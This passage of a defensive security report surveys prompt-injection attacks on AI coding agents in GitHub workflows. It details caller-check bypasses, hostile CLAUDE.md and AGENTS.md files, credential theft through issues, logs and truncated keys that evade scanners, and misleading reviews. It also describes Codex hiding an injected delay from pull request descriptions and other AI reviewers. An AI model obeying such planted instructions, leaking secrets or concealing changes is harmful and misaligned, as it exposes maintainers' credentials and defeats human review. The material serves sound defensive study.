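RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, examined the same function and lines of code as Wiz and showed in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the flaw in claude-code-action had been more serious. The action has a tag mode, which responds when someone mentions Claude, and an agent mode, which runs a prompt written in advance by the maintainer. Tag mode also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human, but agent mode did not, so an outsider's App could start agent mode with the default settings.

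The two findings therefore concern one flaw but differ on how far it reached. Wiz's narrower description would fit tag mode, or the action after Anthropic added the human check to agent mode on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report. The published accounts do not show which version Wiz examined or who found the flaw first. By November 2025, Anthropic had written in the action's documentation, *Security*, that bots could not start it by default. Maintainers who read this were relying on a protection that agent mode did not yet have.

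RyotaK traced what an attacker could do after getting in. Anthropic's own Claude Code repository used agent mode to triage issues. A crafted issue could lead the agent to read its environment variables, where the runner keeps credentials, and copy them into the issue for anyone to see. An attacker could use these credentials to obtain a token with write access to the repository's code and workflow files. The claude-code-action repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have used the same method to alter the action itself and reach the projects that depend on it. RyotaK includes a picture of a test commit made through the flaw but reports no attacks through the App route. The misuse he does report, including the Cline compromise, involved workflows that maintainers had opened to everyone.

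The other failure involves Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's libraries. Some maintainers configure claude-code-action to accept runs started by Dependabot so that the agent can review those updates. But other people can instruct Dependabot through comments, and Wiz showed that an attacker could use a comment to make it act on the attacker's own pull request. GitHub then recorded Dependabot as the account behind the event, so the action ran with the attacker's text. Wiz's logs show the action blocking a run under the attacker's name, then accepting the next one under Dependabot's.

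Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The check also has to establish who wrote the text that the agent will read. A better permission lookup would not solve the problem, because Dependabot really did cause the event. OpenAI has since removed Dependabot from the accounts that codex-action trusts. GitHub's newer platform rules on who can start workflows can also let Dependabot start them, and maintainers should assume that this exception has the same weakness until someone tests it.

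### What a maintainer's approval covers

Human approval avoids mistaken identity because a maintainer decides on each run. GitHub (2021) introduced it in April 2021 for pull requests from first-time contributors. According to GitHub's documentation, its purpose is to prevent compute abuse, in which strangers use GitHub's machines for their own work. An attacker can get past a rule for first-time contributors by contributing something harmless first. As the runner vendor RunsOn explains, the approval setting also has no effect on `pull_request_target`, the pull request trigger that comes with secrets.

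GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes, especially those to workflow files. That is good advice for finding hostile code, but an injection can be an ordinary sentence in the pull request's description or in an HTML comment that GitHub doesn't display. claude-code-action removes HTML comments and invisible characters before building its prompt, but it doesn't remove plainly worded instructions from the visible text.

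Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval would stop every attack in their study, because the agent would never run. Once a maintainer grants approval, the agent is fully exposed again. Approval does not remove anything from the text or limit what the agent can do afterwards, so it helps only when the maintainer recognises the attack.

In August 2026, GitHub added another form of approval, automatically holding runs it considers suspicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale*, GitHub introduced the hold after incidents involving compromised accounts and malicious changes to automation files, and has not disclosed its criteria. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it would stop a run triggered by an issue that contains only persuasive English.

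The text can also change between approval and the moment the agent reads it. RyotaK found a way to exploit this by combining two workflows. The attacker first uses a triage workflow open to everyone to obtain a token that can edit issues. The attacker then waits for a trusted user to open an issue that mentions Claude, and rewrites it before the agent fetches the text. The caller check passes because the trusted user started the run. Anthropic then made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

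A later version still had a gap. Sood explains in *Claude Code Action Bug* that, for runs started by a label, the action checked the permissions of one event's author but took the cut-off time for new text from a different event. Jha shows in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that someone with only the triage role could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run, then move the cut-off forward so that the run included newer text. The attacker needed a role in the project, so the flaw was less exposed than one any GitHub user could exploit, but it was still rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

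### The cost of a refused attack

The project pays for the model even when it refuses an instruction, because the model has to read the instruction first. Isbarov and colleagues use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that exploits this. The attacker, who needs only a free account, fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and induces the agent to produce a very long response.

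The costs come from Anthropic's review workflow running Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A full-length description is about 22,100 tokens, and the tested setting allowed 32,000 tokens of output. If the model read the description once and gave one answer of maximum length, the cost would be:

(22,100 × $5 + 32,000 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.11 + $0.80 = $0.91

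The compliant run cost $1.11. The action sends the whole conversation back to the model each time the agent takes a step, so the owner pays for the same input several times. A run in which the model refused cost $0.32, all of it for input. At these prices, $0.32 covers about 64,000 tokens, nearly three times the length of the description.

A hundred hostile pull requests would run up a bill of between $32 and $111, depending on how many the model refused. At four minutes per run, they would also use 400 minutes of runner time. Isbarov and colleagues extrapolated these totals from single runs and did not carry out a sustained attack. GitHub's rate limits or a spending cap could stop a real attack before it reached them.

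The estimate also assumes that a stranger can start the agent while it has access to the model key. The default caller check in claude-code-action would prevent that, and so would GitHub's rule on secrets for forks under `pull_request`. If a maintainer has removed both protections, a better model would reduce the bill by about 70% at most. An attacker could also go beyond 100, and even $111 would be noticeable to a volunteer who pays for the key personally, though a company might miss it.

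The attack worked in all five runs against each of the four workflows tested, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Removing the agent's tools did not help. Isbarov and colleagues recommend filtering by author and rejecting oversized text before it reaches the model. The size limit would also block some large but legitimate pull requests. They also describe, but did not test, a related attack in which someone submits prohibited material until the model provider suspends the project's key. Reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary fault.

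### Defaults for action authors and settings for maintainers

An action author should ship an action that only accounts with write access can start, as Wiz recommends for every action that has no check today. This rule should apply in every mode. The action should check each account's permissions on GitHub, whether the account belongs to a person or an App, and ignore text that anyone adds or edits after the trigger. Maintainers who want to admit bots should have to name each one. codex-action already requires this for custom bots, and OpenAI's *Security* documentation specifies that the list does not accept a wildcard.

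Published examples need the same care, because maintainers copy them. RyotaK found that Anthropic's example for issue triage let any account start the agent, and that many repositories had inherited the setting. Isbarov and colleagues later tested an unmodified version with that setting, using issue text written to obtain the project's token. The attack failed in all five runs on each of three Claude models. That is encouraging, but five failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 43%, so they don't show that the example is safe.

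With a closed default, a new triage agent would ignore the public until the maintainer changed a setting. That is a reasonable tradeoff for making the maintainer decide, especially if the action also logs a warning about the risk.

Maintainers should leave the caller check on, and add one to the workflow file if the action has none. If an agent can run commands or change code, someone with write access should read the thread and then start the run, either with a mention or with a label that doesn't carry over to later commits. Maintainers should keep Dependabot off the list of accepted bots unless the action can check who wrote the text. Jobs that need no secrets should use the `pull_request` trigger.

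Maintainers can enforce these choices with a policy that GitHub applies before any workflow starts, so a mistake in one workflow file does not undo them. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules that limit which events and accounts can start a workflow, and an evaluation mode that shows what a rule would block. The rules apply to whole repositories, so a rule meant to keep strangers from starting the agent could also stop the ordinary tests on their pull requests. Maintainers should try a rule in evaluation mode first.

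It is less clear whether a project should ever let everyone start an agent. Anthropic's documentation allows it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues. RyotaK advises against it even then, because permission to label issues also lets an attacker edit or delete them, and the workflow still has the key to the model account. He has also reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. A project that receives a few issues a day should take his advice, because a maintainer can label them by hand. A project that receives hundreds has more to gain from opening a labelling agent to the public, but it should give that agent a separate model key with a low spending limit.

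## Keeping a contributor's files from becoming the agent's instructions

A maintainer who starts an agent on a stranger's pull request passes the caller check, but the agent may work in a folder that contains the stranger's files. Most of these files are material to review, but a few may be instruction files, which the agent takes as guidance from the project.

### Why projects write instruction files

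Anthropic's Claude Code loads project instructions from CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex from AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI from GEMINI.md. The three companies' actions run these command-line programs. Without an instruction file, maintainers would have to repeat the project's conventions in every prompt. Anthropic's guide to claude-code-action suggests using the file for code style, review criteria and project-specific rules. GitHub's example instructions for Copilot code review, its own reviewing agent, include looking for passwords left in the code and checking that every public function has documentation.

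Each program loads its file differently. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Codex searches the directory tree, while Gemini CLI loads the file as trusted memory. Anthropic says Claude Code reads the files in and above its working directory when a session starts, and those in subdirectories when it opens something there.

Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message right after the system prompt. Anthropic describes the file as context rather than enforced configuration, and nothing technical forces the model to follow it. But claude-code-action also instructs the model to "always read and follow" the file. CLAUDE.md gets its authority from that instruction and from its position in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it.

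### How an unmerged file gets into the trusted place

To review a pull request, a workflow often checks out its merge commit, which is the project as it would look after the merge. If the pull request adds or edits a CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code loads the contributor's version as the project's own, before it reads the change and before any maintainer has accepted it.

GitHub's rule on secrets for forks limits who can do this. Anthropic's guide gives that rule as the reason its example review workflow covers only pull requests from branches in the same repository. A stranger's file is more likely to reach an agent if a project uses `pull_request_target` and checks out the fork's files, or if a maintainer mentions the agent in a comment on a stranger's pull request. The maintainer's comment passes the caller check and starts a workflow that has secrets. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action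 Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that claude-code-action then checks out the pull request's branch automatically.

Some configuration files can cause code to run as well as influence the model. For example, .mcp.json lists programs that give Claude Code extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. claude-code-action used to enable every program on the list. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) describes how an attacker could add their own program to the list in a pull request, and the runner would execute it once a maintainer or an automatic trigger started the agent. Better model training would not have prevented this, because the program could run without any action by the model.

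### The same request by two routes

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test agents under real conditions. For each run, it creates a temporary public repository, adds the workflow and the secrets it needs, and opens a hostile issue or pull request. After GitHub finishes the job, GitInject inspects the result and deletes the repository. Real runs include details that simulated tests tend to leave out, such as where the checkout step stores a credential.

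The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, running each one five times with each model they chose for it. Attacks succeeded in 15 of the combinations with at least one model. GitInject detected theft by looking for the stolen information in the repository. For attacks meant to mislead a review, a language model judged whether the agent had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves.

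The researchers delivered two of the attacks both in the pull request's description and in an instruction file, with the same request each time, so the results can be compared directly. One was meant to make the agent publish a credential, and the other to get a flawed change past review. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. The middle column also includes attacks through issues, which have no instruction-file version, and leaves out the attack on the project's bill.

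| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
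| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven followed both instructions when they were in a file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused them in both places. For the other seven models, testing the same two instructions in both places gives 14 comparisons. In ten, the instruction worked only from the file, and in four it worked from both places.

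Where a request appears can greatly affect whether an agent follows it. In Google's agent, none of the three Gemini models revealed the project's model key when the pull request's description asked for it, but all three revealed it in every run when the same request came from GEMINI.md.

This is probably because developers have trained their models to resist instructions in descriptions, whereas the models are told to follow the file. According to Isbarov and colleagues, refusing a description depends on the model, but the program around the model loads the file. Training the model against hostile descriptions therefore doesn't affect whether the file is loaded.

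The resistance of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is encouraging, but the experiment can't show whether it comes from greater capability, training or the system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both files, so a maintainer can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

### How far the results reach

Every combination on GitHub gave the same result in all five runs, which looks more conclusive than it is. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers use (the Wilson interval) is

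z² ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For five runs, the upper end is 3.84 ÷ 8.84, or 43.4%, so an attack that failed in every test might still work about two times in five. Bringing the upper end below 5% would take 73 failures in a row. An attack that succeeded in all five runs may have a true success rate as low as 56.6%.

The evidence that the routes differ is much stronger than the evidence for either rate alone. Suppose a model were equally likely to obey a request from the file and from the description, and the runs were independent. The chance that all five attempts by a given route would succeed and all five by the other would fail is then at most (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%.

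The result also held when the requests were reworded. Isbarov and colleagues had a language model write ten new versions of each request for each route, and tried each version once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the versions in files worked, and all those in descriptions failed.

The study is weaker evidence on whether a stranger can get a file in front of these agents. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, which withholds secrets such as the model's API key from pull requests that come from forks. By default, claude-code-action would also have refused to run for an author without write access. Isbarov and colleagues assume the attacker works from a fork, but they don't explain how their runs got past these restrictions. Their Claude and Codex results are best read as showing what happens once a hostile file is in place. This doubt doesn't apply to Google's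 workflow, because the researchers had changed its trigger to one that supplies secrets.

The results may also be out of date. All nine models now have successors, and Anthropic's guide uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its example. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing, so the vendors may since have changed the actions too.

To find out whether the problem is specific to GitHub, the researchers tried the two attacks on Claude Code workflows they wrote for GitLab, another hosting platform, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On both platforms, each attack succeeded in all five runs when the requests were in the file. When the same requests were in a description, they always failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, however, a token was stolen in all five runs and the review was misled in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face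 agent did not separate the description from trusted guidance, but they didn't confirm this. These tests didn't cover GitLab's own agent, GitLab Duo.

### A review that overlooks a planted flaw

In the attack on a review, the researchers' pull request adds a security module to Flask, a Python web framework. The module compares a secret token in each request with the expected one. This check is meant to block cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attack does not make the agent leak anything or run a harmful command.

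The planted flaw is that this comparison can finish sooner when an early character is wrong, so an attacker who measures response times may be able to work out the token gradually. The code includes a false comment that the comparison always takes the same time.

The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md stating that such comparisons are outside the reviewer's scope because a separate security team handles them. Claude reported the flaw when this file was absent, but when it was present, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately, and raised only matters unrelated to security.

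This attack is hard to prevent because there is little to detect. It doesn't require a shell, so removing the agent's shell won't stop it. It exposes no credentials in comments or logs. The harm is that the agent leaves out a warning, and an automatic check can't detect the omission unless the flaw is already known. An honest project might also give the same instruction, since large projects do divide reviews between teams.

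A project can stop the agent from merging changes and leave that decision to a person. Isbarov and colleagues found that the agent's review was still misleading under this restriction. This matters most when a maintainer reads the agent's summary first to decide which parts of a change need attention. If the summary wrongly says that security code is safe, it could be worse than no review.

The new or edited CLAUDE.md appears in the list of changed files, which gives the maintainer one good clue. But the maintainer could still miss instructions inside the file. Isbarov and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration that used invisible characters to hide instructions in such files from human reviewers.

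### Files that appear while the job is running

An instruction file can reach the agent without being part of the pull request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. The test used a small program that prints a greeting and depends on a library the team had written for the test. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting. While Codex worked, the build step ran the library. The library first checked whether it was in Codex's environment, so that it would do nothing unusual on a developer's own computer, and then wrote a new AGENTS.md.

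Codex followed the instructions in the file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. The file also contained an instruction to keep the delay out of the pull request's description, and Codex added a code comment with a request that other AI tools not mention the delay in their summaries.

The attack requires a malicious library in the project, and such a library can already run code during the build, so OpenAI judged that the attack added little to the existing risk. But steering the agent also lets the attacker get a change into a pull request that the developer expected and might well merge. Without that, a library confined to Codex's environment, which had no internet access in this test, would have had trouble doing lasting damage. NVIDIA recommends fixing the exact versions of libraries, protecting AGENTS.md from changes and watching for unexpected edits to it.

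The agent can also write to its instruction file itself. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 in which text from a stranger's issue ended up in AGENTS.md on the first pass, and Codex loaded it as instructions on the second. An agent that reads public issues should therefore not have permission to edit its instruction files.

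### Three remedies

A project can load instruction files only from its trusted branch, delete them from the checkout before the agent starts, or refuse to run the agent on pull requests that change them.

| Remedy | What the project gives up | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Load instructions from the trusted branch | Contributors can't try out new instructions before a merge | Hostile files that someone has already merged, or that a program writes after the agent starts |
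| Delete the files from the checkout | The agent works without the project's guidance and can't review changes to the deleted files | Instruction files that the maintainer didn't know to delete |
| Refuse pull requests that change the files | Honest updates to the files get no automatic review | Instruction files missing from the maintainer's list, and files that a library writes |

Loading instruction files from the trusted branch is the best general choice because the agent can follow the project's real conventions, which are already on its main branch, without obeying a stranger's edits. Isbarov and colleagues argue that projects need some channel the agent will obey, so removing the agent's trust in these files would remove the feature. That is a good argument against telling the model to ignore instruction files, but loading them from the trusted branch keeps that channel.

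Restoring the old version of CLAUDE.md doesn't remove a second instruction file that the pull request adds elsewhere, so the workflow must also delete instruction files that don't exist on the trusted branch. It should do this just before the agent starts, after any step that installs libraries, because a malicious library could otherwise write a new file after the cleanup. A library that runs during the agent's task, as NVIDIA's did, could still write one.

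For workflows with access to secrets, Anthropic's security documentation recommends checking out the trusted branch as the main folder and putting the pull request's files in a subfolder. This does much to keep a contributor's files from becoming the agent's instructions, but it may leave a gap. Claude Code normally loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when it reads other files there. If that applies to this subfolder, the agent would pick up the contributor's instructions partway through the review. Before using this layout, maintainers should test it with a harmless instruction file in the subfolder and see whether the agent obeys.

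Deleting the files is cruder but easy to do in any workflow. Isbarov and colleagues removed every file ending in .md, which stopped the instruction-file attacks in their tests. This also removed ordinary documentation, which uses the same format.

A common way to keep the agent from running is to have GitHub skip the workflow based on which files a pull request changes. The researchers point out that a rule that skips changes to CLAUDE.md has no effect if the attacker also changes an ordinary source file. The workflow has to stop if any changed file is on the list of blocked files.

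### Only the vendor knows the full list

Deleting or blocking instruction files requires a complete list of them, and the vendor decides which files belong on it. Isbarov and colleagues tested only files ending in .md. They note that Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from another type of file, and that claude-code-action supports custom tools written as programs. They did not test whether an attacker could use either.

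The list of files an agent reads as instructions can also change without any action by the project. GitHub (2026) announced on 18 June that Copilot code review would read AGENTS.md. On 17 July, GitHub (2026) added REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md, so a list that a maintainer had completed for Copilot in June was now missing files. A file written for one company's agent can now also steer another company's agent.

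The vendors have responded to the problem in different ways.

| Product | Treatment of files in a pull request | What a maintainer should do |
|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | From version 1.0.74, restores the .claude/ folder and .mcp.json from the target branch before the agent starts | Update old fixed versions, and test whether a changed CLAUDE.md in the main folder still takes effect |
| codex-action | OpenAI's sample review workflow checks out the merge commit, including any AGENTS.md in it | Restore AGENTS.md from the trusted branch before the agent starts |
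| run-gemini-cli | Since a change in April 2026, automated runs no longer trust the working folder automatically | Update, and don't mark a folder with a stranger's files as trusted |
| Copilot code review | Since July 2026, reads instructions from the pull request's own branch | Disregard its review if the pull request changes an instruction file |

Anthropic made its change in response to the .mcp.json flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* lists only the .claude/ folder and .mcp.json as restored, so the fix may not protect a CLAUDE.md in the main folder. Anthropic also publishes claude-code-base-action, a simpler component that neither restores these files nor checks the caller.

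OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* gives maintainers a sample workflow that would put a contributor's AGENTS.md in the folder where Codex starts. The sample keeps the repository token out of the checked-out files, which makes the token harder to steal, but the contributor's file could still influence what the agent does.

Google treated automatic trust in the working folder as a serious vulnerability. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, earlier versions trusted the folder in automated runs, including when they loaded configuration and environment variables from it. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists the flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Google accepted that the fix might break existing workflows.

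GitHub moved in the opposite direction in July, when Copilot code review began reading its instructions from the branch that contains the change instead of the branch that would receive it. GitHub says this lets people test new instructions before merging them. That is sensible when the author already has write access, but GitHub's description of the rule makes no exception for forks. If there is none, a stranger can supply the instructions for the review of their own code. Copilot's reviews run behind a firewall by default, which makes it harder to send data out but doesn't prevent those instructions from making the agent leave out a warning.

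GitInject did not test Copilot, so its results don't show how often such an attack would work. GitHub could keep most of the convenience by reading instructions from the pull request only when its author has write access, and from the trusted branch otherwise. GitHub already records which accounts have write access, and maintainers would not need to keep a list of files.

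## Limiting the credentials, tools and network access the agent holds

Caller checks and trusted instruction files keep many hostile instructions away from an agent, but Wiz advises maintainers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed. The damage from a successful injection depends on what the agent can reach at that moment. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

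Microsoft (2026) recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says that no workflow should combine all three of untrusted input, tool access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Willison's lethal trifecta is similar but concerns only data theft. The Rule of Two also covers an agent that reads public issues and can push code, provided the maintainer counts the repository as a sensitive system.

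The rule applies to secrets that the agent's tools can reach. It therefore allows an ordinary automatic reviewer that reads strangers' pull requests, uses a paid model key and posts comments, provided its tools can't reach the key. The program that runs the agent needs the key to call the model, but the tools that read files and post comments don't. Several published leaks happened because the tools could reach the key.

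### What is within reach on a runner

| Within reach | How it gets there | How a maintainer can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | GitHub creates it for each job, and the checkout step saves a copy on disk by default | Grant only the permissions the task needs, and turn off the saved copy |
| Model key | The maintainer stores it as a secret, and the agent's program uses it to call the model | Use a separate key for each workflow, with a spending limit |
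| Cloud and registry credentials | Login steps earlier in the job write them to files | Log in to those services in a different job |
| Workflow log | The runner records what each step prints, and outsiders can read the logs of a public repository | Leave detailed output off |
| Other network hosts | A runner can normally reach the whole internet, though some agents' sandboxes restrict it | Allow only the hosts the task needs |

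These credentials differ in how long they last and how much access they give. The repository token expires with the job, so an attacker who steals it has to use it quickly, but a model key works until someone revokes it. A maintainer can also give an agent a personal token, which may give access to far more than one repository. Isbarov and colleagues tested an example workflow from Cline that anyone could start by mentioning the agent in a comment. An issue led the agent, running GPT-4o mini, to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply, so the agent probably held a personal token.

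Some credentials end up in files by accident. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the whole command in that file, including any password. Anyone can read a public file without an injection, but in a private repository the checkout would give the agent access to the same file.

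### GitHub as the way out

In December 2025, Daelman of the security company Aikido showed in *PromptPwnd* that an agent's ordinary permission to edit issues is enough to publish stolen credentials. His main case was the workflow that triaged issues for Google's Gemini CLI.

That agent could run only four kinds of shell command: one to print text, and three to view, edit and comment on issues. Its environment held the project's Gemini key, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token with write access to issues and pull requests. Daelman tested the workflow on a private copy with test credentials. His test issue looked like a bug report but contained instructions, which the agent followed, replacing the issue's text with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. On the real repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

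Google's maintainers had sensibly set the workflow to pass the issue's text through environment variables, which prevents script injection. This made no difference here because the model still read the text. Limiting the agent to a short list of tools didn't help much either, since an agent that can see a key and edit a public page can already leak the key.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published similar attacks on agents from three companies, under the name Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, and credits Johns Hopkins University researchers with helping. The attacker puts instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via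 prompt injection* explains that the agents also leak the stolen credentials through GitHub. Google's agent published the full Gemini key in an issue.

In Guan's account of the Copilot attack, which ThreatCluster republished, GitHub had added three protections that operate while the agent runs: it filtered credentials out of the environment, scanned for secrets and put the agent behind a network firewall. Guan reports getting past all three. A firewall alone can't prevent this kind of leak, because the agent has to reach GitHub to do its job. Other researchers' cases show how environment filters and secret scanners can also fail.

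### Credentials that a filter leaves behind

When a maintainer lets accounts without write access start claude-code-action, the action runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes credentials from their environment. Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside this sandbox, in the main program, which still held the model key. Linux makes a running program's environment readable as a special file, so an injected instruction to read that file gave the agent the key. Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

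Google's Gemini CLI had a comparable gap. It removes the model key from the environment of the commands it runs but keeps the key in its own environment. In the GitInject tests, instructions in GEMINI.md led the agent to recover the key from there with ordinary shell commands.

Both companies had recognised the danger and protected the most obvious route. A maintainer could not reasonably have noticed what the companies missed, because nobody would expect from the name "read" that a tool can reach the model key. The action author is best placed to apply the same isolation to every tool.

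Cleaning the environment also does not remove credentials stored in files. Wiz lists common login steps for Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Azure and Docker that write credentials to the runner's disk. The checkout step can also write an SSH key there, which gives access to a repository. These files may be more valuable than a model key because many of them give access to a company's infrastructure.

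In Wiz's test, a triage workflow reached Gemini through Google Cloud, so an earlier step had left a Google credential file on the runner. The text of an issue requested what looked like routine project housekeeping, with the result to be posted in a new issue. Gemini refused to post it there but printed the file's contents in the workflow log. According to Wiz, models have learned to be very careful with a workflow's named secrets but may not recognise a credential in a file that another step created.

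When Wiz tried the same attack on claude-code-action, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did recognise the credentials, but only after reading the file. Because the workflow had detailed output turned on, the log recorded what the model read before it could decide to withhold anything. Maintainers often turn on detailed output to debug a failing workflow, and they should do so in a private copy of the repository.

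### Scanners that look for familiar keys

GitHub looks for known credential formats and hides them in places such as logs, issues and pull requests. Microsoft got around this by asking the agent to remove part of the key before printing it, and GitHub's scanner did not detect the altered key. An attacker could easily restore the missing part. Microsoft presented the request as a compliance review, which made the model less likely to refuse.

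Apiiro found the same limitation in scanners that developers run on their own files. These scanners look for the prefixes and long random strings typical of service keys, so they mostly miss a password that is an ordinary word in a command. They are useful against accidental leaks, where nobody has tried to disguise the credential, but they are not a reliable way to stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

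### Restrictions that the surrounding software failed to enforce

The harness is the software around a model that runs its tools, checks permissions and controls where output goes. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented flaws in the harnesses of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) lists three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex, all of which the vendors had fixed by then.

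Elad Meged, the Novee engineer who found them, tested the vendors' own repositories in the configurations those vendors ship. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes one sequence. An agent reads a bug report in a pull request's description, takes some shell commands from it, gets them approved as safe, and posts their output on the thread. The approval and the posting together publish whatever the commands found, although Meged says that "neither decision is wrong alone".

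Anthropic fixed each flaw in Claude Code as Meged reported it, and he then looked for another. SC Media reports that one later method had the agent encode stolen information in its requests to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. A list of permitted hosts would have stopped this only if Hugging Face was not on it. Many projects have a good reason to allow that site, but anyone can open an account there, as they can on GitHub and most package registries. Maintainers should therefore consider whether strangers can receive data through a host, as well as whether the company running it is reputable.

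Gemini CLI failed more simply. Meged used the settings that Google recommended for workflows with untrusted input and found that the program did not enforce one of the configured restrictions when it ran a command. The finding became part of the Gemini CLI advisory with the maximum severity score. According to Mynavi News, an attacker could have stolen a GitHub token, altered Gemini CLI's main repository, and from there reached organisations that use the program. Google was responsible for this failure, because a maintainer who followed its documentation had done what anyone could reasonably ask.

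The Codex flaw allowed text from an issue to end up in AGENTS.md in the Black Hat demonstration. Mynavi News attributes the flaw to an error in the rules for marking files as read-only. Keeping each stage of a workflow in its own folder would have limited the damage by preventing later stages from loading what earlier ones wrote. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) recommends isolated execution, least privilege and monitoring.

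Automatic command approval is therefore a weak safeguard for an unattended agent. The harness has to classify a command as safe or unsafe before running it, often without information about where the output will go. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that it had defeated automatic command approval in two coding agents. RyotaK also found about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system. Automatic approval saves a developer from constant interruptions, but in a repository workflow it's safer to leave out a tool the agent doesn't need than to rely on the harness to approve only harmless uses of it.

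### Defences measured against nine attacks

Isbarov and colleagues used the GitInject system to compare several defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four steal a credential and four make the agent overlook a planted flaw. In each group of four, one attack comes through the pull request's description and three through instruction files. The ninth attack runs up the project's model bill.

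To test whether the defences made the agents less useful, the researchers also gave the agents five review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests and spotting outdated documentation. They ran every task and attack five times under each defence.

| Defence | Useful tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
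| Don't save the checkout credential | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misleading reviews, the bill |
| Remove Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, the bill |
| Accept only known authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything, though the agent can't merge |
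| First three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A misleading review through the description, the bill |
| First three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this set |

Turning off the saved checkout credential takes one line in the workflow file. It stops three of the four thefts because the token they rely on is no longer on disk. It does not stop the fourth, which targets the Gemini key, because the checkout step never handles that key. The researchers recommend this setting for every repository, with or without an AI agent.

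Turning off the saved token had no downside in these tests, partly because none of the five tasks appears to involve pushing code. A workflow that commits fixes may depend on the token and would need another way to authenticate. GitHub could stop saving the token by default in its checkout action, which would protect projects whose maintainers don't know about the setting but would also break some existing workflows.

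Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts because each relied on shell commands. It can't stop a misleading review or an attack that runs up the bill, because neither needs a shell. The task that the agent could no longer complete required shell commands.

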